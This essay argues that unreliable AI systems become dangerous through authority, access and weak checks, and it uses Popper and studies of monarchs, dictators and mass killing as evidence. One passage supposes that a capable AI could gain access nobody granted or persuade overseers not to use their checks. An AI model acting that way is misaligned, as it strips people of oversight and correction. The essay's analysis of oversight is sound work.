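# The risk from giving authority to mediocre AI systems

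## Why would a mediocre AI system be dangerous?

People and institutions hand decisions to software, and some of that software is too unreliable for the decisions it gets. If those decisions affect many people and nobody can block or reverse them, even a mediocre system could do very large harm, just as people of unremarkable ability have done terrible damage once they held power. A smaller group of writers focuses on this danger. Most writing about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and the fear that such a system would outmanoeuvre anyone who tried to control it.

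### Marcus's argument and its forerunners

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus called this worry "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI. He meant systems like the GPT-4 and Bing chatbots of that spring, which were unreliable but already had huge numbers of users and a growing ability to act on the outside world. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just voiced alarm about where AI was heading, and Marcus was also alarmed, but for a different reason. "AGI risk", the risk from artificial general intelligence, was not his immediate concern because he did not expect machines to improve themselves rapidly beyond human control, at least not soon.

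People who were perhaps cleverer than average, but not geniuses, have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history. Marcus concluded that the critical variable is in many ways power rather than intelligence, and that power "often caches out as access". His extreme example is a single idiot with the nuclear codes. He argued that language models did little harm as laboratory curiosities, but became more dangerous once criminals knew about them and companies began connecting them to other software. He pointed to Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool.

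Much of the essay is about criminals. It draws on a Europol report about phishing, impersonation and propaganda, where a person is in control and uses the model as a tool. If anything, the model's unreliability reduces the harm in those cases. The more distinctive part of the argument is about an organisation that connects an unreliable system to something important, so that the system's own mistakes cause the damage.

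The idiot in the nuclear example can destroy the world only because physicists and engineers built an arsenal and officers stand ready to obey a code. The example shows that whoever gives the order need not be very capable, but it still depends on a great deal of capability in the machinery and the chain of command.

Marcus had made the same point in The Wall Street Journal in December 2014. In a passage reproduced by the website OODA Loop, Marcus wrote that a machine need not be superintelligent to do a lot of damage "if it is sufficiently empowered". The example was the stock-market flash crash, in which minor bugs in trading programs had cost hundreds of millions of dollars within minutes, and Marcus asked what similar bugs would do in driverless cars. A published summary of the article, *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet* (Marcus, 2014), lists two remedies: funding for research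 on program verification, which aims to show that software meets its specification, and laws on the use of automated systems in risky applications. *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (Nelson, 2014) cites a broader complaint from the same article, that nobody had a way to predict or regulate what would come next. Flash crashes illustrate the mechanism of harm well, but they are a weaker guide to its scale, since a bad ruler can do far more damage than a financial loss of that size.

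The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015) came closest to the present form of this claim in *The Singularity*, where he wrote that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He explained that sensible people would let this happen because each step looks worthwhile. It would be foolish to do long sums by hand when a calculator is faster, or to ignore a navigation system that keeps better track of your position than you do. But people credit machines with more understanding than the machines have, and so ask them to do more than they can. Dennett traced this habit to the way people received Eliza, an early chatbot. Meanwhile, people's own skills decay, which makes it harder for them to take the work back.

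Dennett worried about people giving a machine more authority than its competence warrants, which can happen with a fairly good machine as well as a poor one. He did not object to delegation as such. If a diagnostic program proved better than human experts, he thought doctors would have a moral obligation to use it.

Consumers can now give AI systems the kind of access that Marcus worried about in 2023. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on a user's own computer and takes actions without waiting for a prompt. It is most useful when it can run programs and has complete access to the user's digital life, including their inbox and calendar. UnHerd quoted a warning that such agents operate "as 'you'", above the protections that normally stop one application from accessing another's data.

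Agents also work in long chains of steps, and Marcus argued in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* that every step is another chance for error. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, a 100-step task has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake. At 99.9% per step, that chance falls to about 10%. An agent that notices and fixes its own mistakes will do better. The harm from a mistake depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can delete a database may do so by mistake, whereas one that can only write drafts will just produce a bad draft.

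### Popper's question

The political version of this idea is older than computers. In *The Open Society And Its Enemies*, Karl Popper (1945) complained that Plato had set political philosophy on the wrong track by asking who should rule. The question invites answers such as "the wisest" or "the best", which sound useful but don't solve the problem, because even Plato's followers admit that rulers are not always good or wise. Popper proposed asking instead how people can organise their political institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers" cannot do too much damage.

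Popper argued that the old question of who should rule hides an assumption that political power is essentially unchecked. If rulers can do nearly anything with their power, all that remains is to decide who gets it. Without that assumption, it becomes possible to balance the rulers' powers against other powers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* connects this idea to James Madison, who argued in the Federalist Papers that elections were the primary control on government but that experience had taught the need for "auxiliary precautions". Popper himself emphasized the ability to remove rulers. He used "democracy" for governments that the ruled can dismiss without bloodshed, and "tyranny" for those they cannot.

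Popper thought that rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, and had often been below it. But he said his argument did not depend on this opinion. It assumes only that governments are sometimes bad or foolish. He recommended preparing for the worst leaders while still trying to get the best.

Popper's argument also applies to AI systems, though he did not make the connection himself. When people debate which AI system is intelligent enough, or has good enough values, to take over some decision, they are debating who should rule. Popper asked instead what limits the damage if the choice turns out badly, and we can ask that about any system, including a very good one.

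Popper's argument about rulers does not fully match the argument about mediocre AI, in two respects. Popper held that no tyrant has ever had absolute power, because even the strongest depends on secret police and hangmen and must make concessions to them. This is an observation about people who need other people, and it may not apply to software. Popper was also concerned with more than the damage a ruler does. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) argued that even a benevolent dictator would rob everyone else of their responsibility, and so of their rights and duties as human beings. Someone who accepts that will object even to an excellent ruler whom nobody can remove. The argument about mediocre AI does not depend on this claim.

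### Capability, aims, authority, access and checks

Popper's phrase "bad or incompetent" covers two different faults, and Marcus's "power" also covers more than one thing. To keep them apart, suppose a welfare agency pays a disability benefit to 100,000 people. A program reads every file and marks the people who no longer seem to qualify, and it wrongly marks 2 in every 100. The agency could let the program recommend that a caseworker end the payment, let it suspend the payment until a caseworker has looked at the file, or let it cancel the payment permanently.

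The program's capability, meaning how well it sorts the files, is the same in all these arrangements. It gives 2,000 people a wrong mark whatever happens next.

The program's aims are the results it works towards, which may differ from those its owners intended. The agency might tune it to find people who no longer qualify, or to cut spending by a tenth. A more capable program would make fewer mistakes, but under the second aim it could easily do more harm, because it would get better at picking out claimants who are unlikely to appeal.

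Authority is the power to make decisions that take effect on other people or on an institution's resources. The recommending program has none on paper, but a caseworker who approves every recommendation unread has given it the real decision. Access is what the program can technically change, whether or not it is permitted to. If engineers gave the program a password that also allows it to alter payment records, it could cancel benefits without any authority to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that technical access can exceed authorisation, and that written restrictions work only where procedures and technical controls enforce them. A program can also have authority without access. For example, a regulation might make its finding final while a clerk still has to type it into the payment system. Marcus's remark about power and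 access does not separate the two, which is fine as shorthand, but they have to be withdrawn in different ways. Withdrawing authority may take a new regulation, even though an engineer can withdraw a password in a minute.

A check is anyone or anything that can block, reverse or end what the program does. The caseworker is a check if they actually read the file. Other examples are a tribunal that hears appeals and a rule that restarts a suspended payment after two weeks unless an official confirms the suspension. Sienicki and Sienicki add that reviewers need enough information, competence and time, and a practical ability to refuse.

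To illustrate with rough numbers how these things combine, suppose the wrongly marked people would have been entitled to another ten years of payments, caseworkers catch three quarters of the wrong marks, and a suspension lasts two weeks.

| What the program may do | What happens to the 2,000 people | Total weeks without payment |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Caseworkers save 1,500; 500 lose the benefit | 260,000 |
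| Suspend | 1,500 lose two weeks; 500 lose the benefit | 263,000 |
| Cancel permanently | All 2,000 lose the benefit | 1,040,000 |

For the first and last rows the calculation is

H = N × e × (1 − c) × h

where H is the total harm, N the number of cases the program reaches, e its error rate, c the share of errors that a check catches in time, and h the harm from each error that gets through. Capability enters through e. Authority enters through N and h, because it settles which cases the program handles and what it can do to them.

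The table shows nearly the same harm whether the program recommends suspensions or makes them itself, because the same caseworkers check both and almost all the harm comes from the errors they miss. Someone can still lose their home after a fortnight without money, which a count of weeks does not capture. Having a working check makes a much larger difference than choosing between recommending and suspending, and reduces the harm by a factor of four. The agency could get the same improvement by cutting the program's error rate from 2% to 0.5%. If the caseworkers caught only a quarter of the errors, halving the error rate would do more good than employing them. The agency could also give the program full authority over only 5,000 simple files. The harm from its errors would then fall by a factor of twenty, but people would have to decide the other 95,000 cases and would make mistakes too.

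This formula does not generalize far. Sienicki and Sienicki list similar factors, including capability, autonomy, resources, delegated authority and the surrounding controls, but they reject multiplying them in every case because each factor's relevance depends on the route to harm. Multiplying works tolerably for separate benefit claims, but it would fail for a power grid, where one error can set off others.

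### What "mediocre" means

A mediocre AI system, as the term is used here, is one that is too unreliable for the authority it holds, however capable it is at other tasks. This definition is more useful than one based on the particular products Marcus had in mind when he wrote about mediocre AI in 2023, because their successors are far more capable. The benefits program might be adequate for sorting files into an order for caseworkers to read, but with the same error rate it is mediocre when it cancels payments permanently.

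On this reading, a system can prove hard theorems and still be mediocre at deciding welfare claims. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a system that fails nine times and succeeds once is valuable, and the nine failures hurt nobody. No such check exists for a welfare claim. The file may omit the decisive fact, such as a hospital visit that nobody recorded, and the person harmed by a wrong answer is not the person who chose the software. A researcher quoted in the National Academies' *Just how intelligent is artificial intelligence* described a "weird mix of being very smart and very dumb" and said that nobody knows the right tests to give such systems. This unevenness can be called "jagged intelligence", after the title of an essay by Melanie Mitchell (2026), *Jagged Intelligence*. It makes success on one task weak evidence of success on another, which is a problem for any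 institution that chooses software on its general reputation.

If "mediocre" means too unreliable for the authority held, then it is nearly true by definition that mediocre AI with authority is dangerous. The factual questions are how often institutions give AI systems more authority than their reliability justifies, how bad the results are, and whether it works better to improve the system or to limit its authority.

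### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak claim is that an AI system does not need to be highly capable to cause grave harm. A simple or unreliable one can do so if it has enough authority and too few checks. One well-documented case is enough to establish this. A critic would have to show that something else caused the harm in each supposed case. They might argue, for example, that officials had already decided to cut people off and used the software as cover, so the harm came from the officials' aims. They could also argue that institutions reliably notice the problem and withdraw the system's authority before the damage becomes grave.

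The history of human rulers supports the weak claim less than it first appears to. It shows that genius is unnecessary, but even a dull dictator can hold a conversation, make threats and judge whom to trust, and a great deal of software can do none of this. The record of simple software is more relevant to whether ordinary human competence is also unnecessary.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a system can hold a consequential role without surpassing humans in every field, but they deny that this shows moderately capable systems could cause human extinction or another permanent catastrophe. Anyone who claims they could needs to explain each step, including why people could not recover. The most obvious route is through the nuclear codes, which would require explaining how the system got them.

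The strong claim is that authority and checks matter more than capability in determining how much harm a system does. Marcus leans this way when he calls power the critical variable, though in the same essay he declines to rank AI against other dangers, arguing that sepsis deserves attention even if cancer kills more people. The best evidence for the strong claim would be cases in which similar software did very different amounts of harm when given different authority or checks. The claim would be weaker if better systems removed most of the harm even when authority and checks stayed the same. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters: The Effect of European Monarchs on State Performance*, found that a monarch's ability affected the state's performance only where the monarch's power was largely unconstrained. This supports the importance of checks, but it also suggests that ability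 matters a good deal when they are missing.

A deeper problem for the strong claim is that capability and authority may not be separate causes. Dennett's account of delegation implies this, since people hand over decisions to machines that have performed well. A sufficiently capable system might also gain access that nobody meant to give it, or persuade its overseers not to use their checks. If that happened often, capability would be producing the authority, and comparing the two would mean little. The strong claim therefore depends on limits that still hold when the system becomes more capable.

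## Does a ruler's ability matter less when the ruler is checked?

An ideal test would assign rulers of known ability to countries at random, make some of them answer to a parliament, and compare how the countries fared. European hereditary monarchy came close to random assignment, because the crown passed to the next in line whether or not that person was fit to rule. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer used this to estimate how much a monarch's ability mattered between the tenth and eighteenth centuries, and whether it mattered less under a parliament. Their study is the closest thing to a direct test of how capability and checks combine in human rulers.

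### Measuring ability through royal inbreeding

The ability ratings come from Frederick Adams Woods, a lecturer in biology at MIT who published assessments of European royalty in 1906 and 1913. Woods read reference works and national histories and gave each ruler a plus, a minus or a plus-minus for intellect, leaving moral character aside as far as possible. He also graded how well the state did during each reign. The data cover 339 reigns in 13 states, from Portugal to Russia. Woods rated 123 rulers clearly capable, 128 clearly incapable and the rest in between.

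Woods's two sets of grades are closely correlated. When a ruler's ability is one standard deviation higher, which is slightly less than one step on Woods's three-step scale, the state's performance is 0.62 standard deviations higher. But Woods gave both grades, and he may have rated kings higher because their countries prospered. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore added two outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the king: the percentage change in the state's territory during the reign, and the change in the number of people living in cities within its borders. One standard deviation more ability goes with about 11% more territory and 10% more urban population.

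These correlations could still be misleading, because historians may judge conquerors generously and a flourishing state may produce better heirs. The study needed a source of differences in ability that was unrelated to how the state was doing. Economists call such a source an instrument. It must affect the suspected cause, here the ruler's ability, and affect the outcome only through that cause.

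Inbreeding serves as the instrument for a ruler's ability. Royal families married their relatives for centuries, and inbreeding raises the risk of genetic disorders that reduce mental ability. Geneticists measure inbreeding as the probability that a person's two copies of a gene both descend from the same copy in one ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins, 12.5% for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for a child of siblings.

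Carlos II of Spain, who became king in 1665, had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.36%. Half of this came from his parents being uncle and niece, and the other half from earlier marriages between relatives in the family. He began to talk at four and to walk at eight. As an adult he could neither govern nor choose ministers and keep them in power, and Spain declined. Carlos III, who inherited the same throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9%. Woods thought him "not brilliant" but well balanced, and Spain did well under him and the capable ministers he chose. Carlos II's incapacity came from his family tree, not from the state of Spain's finances, so comparing inbred with less inbred monarchs gives some evidence of whether a ruler's ability affects how a country does.

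An increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's inbreeding lowers the ruler's ability by about 0.29 standard deviations and is associated with a 4.7% loss of territory. If the lower ability caused the whole loss, one standard deviation of ability corresponds to 4.7 ÷ 0.29, or about 16% of the state's territory. The same calculation gives about 14% for urban population. Ottinger and Voigtländer imagine Spain with rulers only as inbred as Prussia's average monarch between 1500 and 1790. By a rough calculation, Spain would have gained 58% in European territory instead of losing 7%.

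This reasoning requires that a ruler's inbreeding be unrelated to the existing troubles of the state. If kings in trouble tended to marry relatives to shore up alliances, their inbred heirs would inherit troubled states, and inbreeding would predict decline even if ability did not matter. Ottinger and Voigtländer tried to rule this out by using only the hidden part of inbreeding, which comes from marriages before the parents' generation, and found a somewhat larger effect on territory. They also wrote to six historians of European monarchy, none of whom knew of any evidence that royal families understood the danger of inbreeding. Woods believed that intermarriage among successful dynasties bred better rulers, so any bias in his ratings of rulers would have worked against the result.

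Inbreeding may also have had its effect through temperament, since inbred rulers tended to be less emotionally stable as well. In an exploratory analysis, intellect accounted for about three quarters of inbreeding's effect and temperament for much of the rest.

The effects of inbreeding appear only among the most inbred three tenths of monarchs, so the study provides more evidence about the damage from incapable rulers than about the benefits of brilliant ones. That suits the question about mediocre rulers quite well. The result does not depend on Carlos II and a few similar cases, because the estimated effect on territory is larger when Ottinger and Voigtländer leave out everyone at least as inbred as the child of an uncle and niece.

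### Monarchs with and without parliaments

To measure checks, Ottinger and Voigtländer adapted a seven-point scale that political scientists use to rate the limits on a chief executive, and scored each state year by year. England's score fell from 5 to 1 in 1629, when Charles I dissolved parliament and began raising money without it, and rose again once parliament returned in 1640. They counted a monarch as constrained if the state's average score was above 4 from ten to five years before the reign began. Because those years came before the reign, the monarch cannot have caused the score.

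They then estimated an equation of this form:

change in territory = 0.142 A + 0.036 C − 0.178 (A × C)

A is the ruler's ability in standard deviations, and C is 1 for a constrained ruler and 0 for an unconstrained one. The equation also adjusts for lasting differences between states. For an unconstrained ruler, the last two terms are zero, and an extra standard deviation of ability adds about 14% to the state's territory. For a constrained ruler, the change is 0.142 − 0.178, or about −4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The table gives the corresponding figures for urban population, along with the plain comparisons that do not use inbreeding.

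| Effect of one standard deviation more ability | Territory | Urban population |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained ruler, using inbreeding | +14% | +16% |
| Constrained ruler, using inbreeding | −4% | −7% |
| Unconstrained ruler, plain comparison | +10% | +10% |
| Constrained ruler, plain comparison | 0% | +14% |

The bottom right-hand figure does not fit the pattern, because in the plain comparison able rulers went with growing urban populations whether or not anyone constrained them. Ottinger and Voigtländer base their conclusions on the inbreeding estimates, which is reasonable given the problems with plain comparisons, but their estimate of how constraint changes the effect of ability could be well off. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly an instrument predicts its target, is above 40 for the basic finding that ability matters but 5.3 for the interaction between ability and constraint.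 Researchers usually worry when it falls below about 10.

The main reason is probably that constrained monarchs were rare. *Supplement to History's Masters*, by Ottinger and Voigtländer, lists about 5% of 332 reigns as constrained, or roughly 17 monarchs. The finding that ability stops mattering when a monarch is constrained rests on this small group.

A second measure of constraint, the share of years in which a state's parliament met, performs better, with F-statistics around 30. On this measure, the estimated effect of ability falls to zero where parliament met in about half of all years, and the plain comparisons show the same tendency for both outcomes. But the figures are averages by century, so every seventeenth-century English king gets nearly the same score, even though Charles I ruled without parliament for eleven years. Even so, this measure makes the interaction between ability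 and constraint much more believable than the first measure did alone.

The two measures give conflicting results on whether checks were good for states overall. At average levels of ability, urban population grew faster under constrained monarchs on the first measure. On the second, territory and urban population both grew more slowly where parliaments met often. So the study gives fairly good evidence that checks made the monarch's ability matter less, but no clear evidence that they improved the average result.

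Whether a country had a parliament was also less a matter of chance than whether it had an able king. England had a strong parliament for much of the seventeenth century, but it differed from Spain in many other ways that could have protected it from a bad monarch. Before 1600, the link between a monarch's ability and the state's performance was about as strong in England as in France or Spain, and afterwards it disappeared. This comparison within England helps a little, but a lot else changed there after 1600.

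A check on a monarch is also hard to separate from a loss of authority. A parliament that controls taxation can block the king's plans, but it can also take over decisions that used to be his. Charles II gets the scale's highest score for constraint in the 1650s, when he was living in exile and made no governing decisions. That period does not enter the inbreeding estimates, and the cutoff for a constrained monarch still allows the monarch more effective power than any rival body. Still, some of the result may mean only that a person's ability matters less when other people make the decisions. The ability of those other people, which nobody graded, may then matter a great deal.

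The ratings are another weakness. A research assistant used encyclopaedias to grade 171 of the rulers without consulting Woods, and agreed with Woods on 98 and reached the opposite verdict on 20. The correlation between their grades was about 0.5, which is respectable for judgements about people who died centuries ago but leaves plenty of room for error. The two outcomes also overlap. Able rulers did not make existing cities grow faster, and nearly all of their gain in urban population came from winning or keeping land with cities on it.

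### Leaders who died in office

Most modern leaders do not inherit their positions, so a study of them needs some other element of chance. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used deaths in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. From a list of national leaders in 130 countries since 1945, they found 57 who died this way and whose countries had usable economic data. They compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after it.

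If leaders made no difference, growth would change about as much around their deaths as it did in the same countries at other times. If they did matter, growth would rise sharply after some deaths and fall sharply after others, so the study measured the size of the changes rather than their direction. In Mozambique, one of the more dramatic cases, growth averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and 2.4% a year afterwards.

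Across all 57 deaths, the changes in growth had a variance 31% larger than normal. Jones and Olken convert this ratio, which they call J, into the size of the leaders' effect:

θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

Here θ is the effect on annual growth of one standard deviation in leader quality, σ is the usual variation in a country's growth from year to year (about 6 percentage points), and T is the five years in each comparison. When J is 1.31, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. For the 29 autocrats, J is 1.62 and θ is 2.1 points. For the 22 leaders of democracies, J is 1.00 and θ is zero.

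Among the autocrats, growth changed markedly after the deaths of nine who ruled without political parties, and showed no unusual change after the deaths of fifteen who ruled with them. These groups are tiny, but the result is in the same direction as the one for monarchs and parliaments.

The zero result for democracies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test can detect a leader's influence only when the successor governs differently. If a democracy replaces a dead prime minister with a colleague from the same party who follows the same policies, growth will not change, even if prime ministers matter a great deal. The formula assumes that one leader's quality is unrelated to the next one's, and that assumption seems more doubtful for democracies than for dictatorships.

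"Leader quality" in this study also covers more than ability. Jones and Olken count anything that makes growth differ from one leader to the next, including the leader's aims, and they did not rate anyone's intellect. Machel had nationalised all private land, and his successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved towards free markets and peace with the insurgents. Chissano did not have to be cleverer than Machel to make these changes. The deaths therefore show that who rules matters more when the ruler is unchecked, and the evidence on monarchs suggests that ability is part of the reason.

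However, Jones and Olken found no effect of leaders in the poorest countries, even though 11 of the 15 leaders who died there were autocrats. They speculate that a leader cannot influence much in a failed or very weak state. If that is right, even an unchecked ruler has little effect without officials who carry out orders.

### Does unchecked rule do worse on average?

The findings above don't show that unchecked rulers do worse on average. If checks only narrowed the range of outcomes, they would prevent as many successes as disasters. Jones and Olken note that democratic institutions might have stopped Robert Mugabe's economic policies in Zimbabwe but might also have constrained Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore or Deng Xiaoping in China.

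Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, divide autocracies into institutionalised ones, where a party, legislature or military structure limits the ruler, and personalist ones, where one person or a small elite holds power. They find that between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist autocracies. A gap of one percentage point over fifty years would leave the faster-growing country 64% richer.

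Countries already in trouble may be more likely to fall under personalist rule, so raw averages cannot show whether it causes slow growth. Blattman and colleagues therefore examined how income changed when a country moved from one type of regime to another, controlling for its income over the previous four years, its permanent characteristics and worldwide shocks. Their method still assumes that no hidden cause both changed the regime and hurt the economy.

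The results depend heavily on how one measures personalism. Only two of the six measures tested show a statistically significant penalty relative to institutionalised autocracy. One is based on factors such as how many offices the ruler holds and whether relatives also hold office, and it puts the loss at about 1% of income in the first year. The other counts the branches of government that can veto a change in policy. A third measure also suggests a penalty, but the estimate is imprecise. The remaining three show no sign of a penalty, including the standard rating of executive constraints, which is based on the same scale that Ottinger and Voigtländer adapted for their monarchs.

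Most of the six measures correlate with one another at only around 0.2, and some classify Mao's rule as personalist while others don't. They may be measuring different things. Blattman and colleagues cautiously conclude that whenever autocracies do worse than democracies in these data, the shortfall is in the personalist ones. That makes a penalty for personalist rule plausible, but I would not call it established.

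Part of the penalty could come from unchecked rulers getting worse information. Blattman and colleagues cite the theory that people around a dictator censor themselves for fear of punishment, and that such rulers prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones. If so, the same person would make worse decisions as an unchecked ruler than under a parliament, because they would know less about what was happening. Blattman and colleagues did not test this directly. One of their measures of personalist rule was associated with lower private investment, and another with lower school enrolment and higher child mortality.

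### Can anyone tell which rulers mattered?

Stories about individual leaders are much weaker evidence than they seem. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) accept that leaders matter for economic growth in general, but ask whether anyone can tell which leaders mattered. They borrow a method economists use to estimate how much individual teachers raise test scores.

A leader's effect on growth is hard to measure because a country's growth varies by about 5 percentage points a year for reasons unrelated to its leader, while the leaders' own effects have a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Over a six-year term, this unrelated variation typically shifts average growth by 5 ÷ √6, or about 2 points. Easterly and Pennings ran simulations in which they knew each leader's true effect. Judging leaders by average growth in office gave a typical error of 3.2 points. Assuming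 that all leaders were identical was more accurate, with an error of 1.5 points. Their own method reduced the error only to about 1.3 points.

When Easterly and Pennings applied that method to 650 real leaders, they could distinguish only about 45 leaders' effects from zero. The largest positive effect belonged to Seretse Khama of Botswana. The most significant negative one belonged to Raoul Cédras, a general whose removal of Haiti's elected president led to crippling foreign sanctions. Autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to make the list. Easterly and Pennings found that leader quality varies more in autocracies, but growth there is also noisier, which makes it harder to detect the autocrats who made a difference. The list often changed when they switched to another source of growth data, and some autocracies may exaggerate their figures.

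This is a good reason to distrust any argument that relies on the example of Lee or Machel. But it does not overturn the result from the 57 deaths, because a pattern across many leaders can be real even when nobody can identify which of them produced it.

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, come closer to settling whether unchecked rulers do as much good as harm. Using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010, they compared the number of autocrats who presided over unusually fast or slow growth with the number expected by chance. Autocrats with fast growth were no more common than expected, but those with slow growth were significantly more common. Growth did not change noticeably when the successful autocrats took power, which suggests that they mostly inherited a boom, but it fell when the unsuccessful ones took over.

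It is somewhat circular to choose rulers because growth was low under them and then find that growth fell when they arrived. But the same circularity should have made growth appear to rise under the successful autocrats, and it did not. The difference between the two groups is therefore informative, although the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that unchecked leaders matter more. Rizio and Skali report that earlier work by Easterly found that leader quality varied less in autocracies than in democracies, the reverse of what Easterly and Pennings later found.

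### How ability and checks combine

The evidence from monarchs suggests that a ruler's intellect matters as well as the ruler's power. Under unconstrained kings, one standard deviation of additional ability corresponded to a gain of about a seventh of the state's territory. People living under a ruler whom nobody can check therefore have good reason to want a clever one.

The evidence supports an interaction between ability and checks, meaning that the effect of each depends on the other. In the equation for territory, the effect of adding a constraint is 0.036 − 0.178A, where A is the ruler's ability. The constraint leaves the state with about 21% more territory if the ruler is one standard deviation below average, and about 14% less if the ruler is one standard deviation above. The effect is zero for a ruler slightly better than average. These exact figures aren't reliable, because the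 instrument is weak and only a handful of the monarchs were constrained, but they show why there is no general answer to whether ability or checks matter more.

This makes it harder to defend the general claim that authority and checks matter more than capability. It is still defensible to say that checks largely determine how much harm an incapable ruler does, which is close to Popper's reason for preparing for bad rulers. Hereditary succession gave the 13 states 123 clearly capable rulers and 128 clearly incapable ones, and a state without a parliament had little protection when an incapable one came to the throne. All of this evidence is about human rulers, and it may not apply to machines.

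State performance is also a poor measure of harm. When a king conquers a province, the conquest counts as a success in the data, whatever happened to the people who lived there. France gained 81,000 square kilometres under Charles VII, 57,000 of them from England. Ottinger and Voigtländer found that removing such transfers hardly changes their estimates, so the link between ability and territory is not only due to some kings in the sample taking land from others, but the adjusted figures still don't measure welfare.

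Able monarchs fought fewer foreign wars, and living conditions tended to improve under them, which suggests that ability often helped their subjects too. But a capable ruler with cruel aims could expand the state and enrich its treasury while doing terrible things to part of the population, and would still look successful in these data. The measures of territory and growth reflect mass killing, repression and famine only through their effects on borders and income.

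## Do weak checks explain mass killing and famine?

In *Democracy, Power, And Democide*, the political scientist R. J. Rummel judged governments by how many people they murdered, using estimates for 1900 to 1987. He called such killing democide and summarized his results as "power kills; absolute power kills absolutely".

Rummel compared the 141 of 432 state regimes that had committed democide (murder by government) with 73 that had apparently killed nobody, and scored all 214 on an 18-point scale. Liberal democracies are at the bottom, because elections, a free press, churches and companies limit what the rulers can do. Totalitarian regimes, which control all of these institutions, are at the top. The correlation between a regime's score and the killing of its own people was 0.50, so the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in killing. Killing rose most steeply towards the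 totalitarian end. Only one of the most totalitarian regimes killed fewer than 1,000 of its own people, compared with fifteen of the most democratic.

Rummel used "power" to mean control over the whole of society, which is not quite the same as a lack of checks. He also measured how far a regime centralised political decisions, including whether anything constrained the chief executive, but this predicted killing less well. Saudi Arabia could score higher on this second measure than the Soviet Union, which had a politburo and a legislature, however feeble. An absolute monarch and a totalitarian party both face few formal checks, but a monarch who leaves merchants and clergy alone has limited authority, while the party has authority over nearly everything. Rummel's result suggests that the scope of a ruler's authority matters as well as whether anyone can veto the ruler's decisions. The two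 are hard to separate, though, because independent churches and businesses can also restrain a government.

### Problems with the counts

Rummel conceded that his middle estimates "may be much in error" and relied on the low and high ones to bracket the truth. The highest totals for democracies were below the lowest for authoritarian regimes, and the highest for authoritarian regimes were below the lowest for totalitarian ones. Ordinary counting errors would therefore not change the ranking, provided that the true totals lie between the low and high estimates.

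*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of the famine's death toll ranging from 16.5 million to 45 million. Whether any of these deaths count as murder depends on what one thinks Mao and his colleagues intended or recklessly ignored. That judgement alone can change the number of murders attributed to a regime by tens of millions.

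The sample also overrepresents killers, which make up two thirds of it but only a third of all the regimes Rummel identified. Rummel chose the other 73 himself to represent different cultures and types of government, so we can't use the sample to estimate how likely a typical dictatorship is to kill. Causation may also run the other way, because a regime becomes more totalitarian when it murders rival politicians and priests.

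Killings of foreigners did not fit the pattern. Rummel had expected this. He argued that even democracies develop pockets of unaccountable power in wartime, when secrecy and official lies protect the people in charge. His example was the British bombing of German workers' homes. The explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the checks on a particular decision matter more than the type of government. But it also makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender could look for unaccountable power behind any massacre by a democracy.

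### Votes and vetoes

Democracy combines several features that might prevent killing. Citizens take part in politics, candidates compete for office, and courts and legislatures can block the executive. Gates and Aydin (2006), in *Rulers as Mass Murderers*, examined these features separately. They measured constraints on the executive by counting "veto players", the people or bodies whose agreement a government needs to change policy. They took their cases of mass killing from Rummel and a separate list by the political scientist Barbara Harff.

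Governments facing more constraints were less likely to commit mass killings, while political participation and open competition for executive office made no detectable difference. This is more direct evidence about checks than Rummel's. It is in some tension with Popper's emphasis on the power to dismiss rulers, perhaps because a massacre can be over long before the next election, whereas a legislature or court might refuse to cooperate while it is happening. But countries with many veto players differ from other countries in many ways, so the finding does not show that adding another veto would save lives.

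Comparing dictatorships with one another avoids some of this difficulty. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) used a graded measure of personal rule and found that repression increased as power became more personal. This result is clearer than the mixed findings on personalist rule and economic growth. But repression also includes acts such as imprisonment and torture, so the study provides only indirect evidence about mass killing.

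*How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) attributes nearly 85% of mass killings by governments between 1989 and 2010 to dictatorships. This figure excludes the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which the book treats as too hard to classify. Dictatorships rule roughly 40% of countries. If that share had held throughout the period, the rate of mass killings per country would have been about eight times as high in dictatorships as in democracies. But the book also stresses that many dictatorships refrain from oppressing their citizens. Weak checks allow a ruler to kill on a large scale, but presumably most rulers who could do so don't want to.

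### Is civil war a better explanation?

*State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (Krain, 1997) argued that openings in the political order, such as civil wars, unconstitutional seizures of power and decolonisation, predict genocide and politicide (the mass murder of political opponents) better than concentrated power does. Involvement in a civil war was the most consistent predictor that either would begin. These openings also best explained how severe the killing became.

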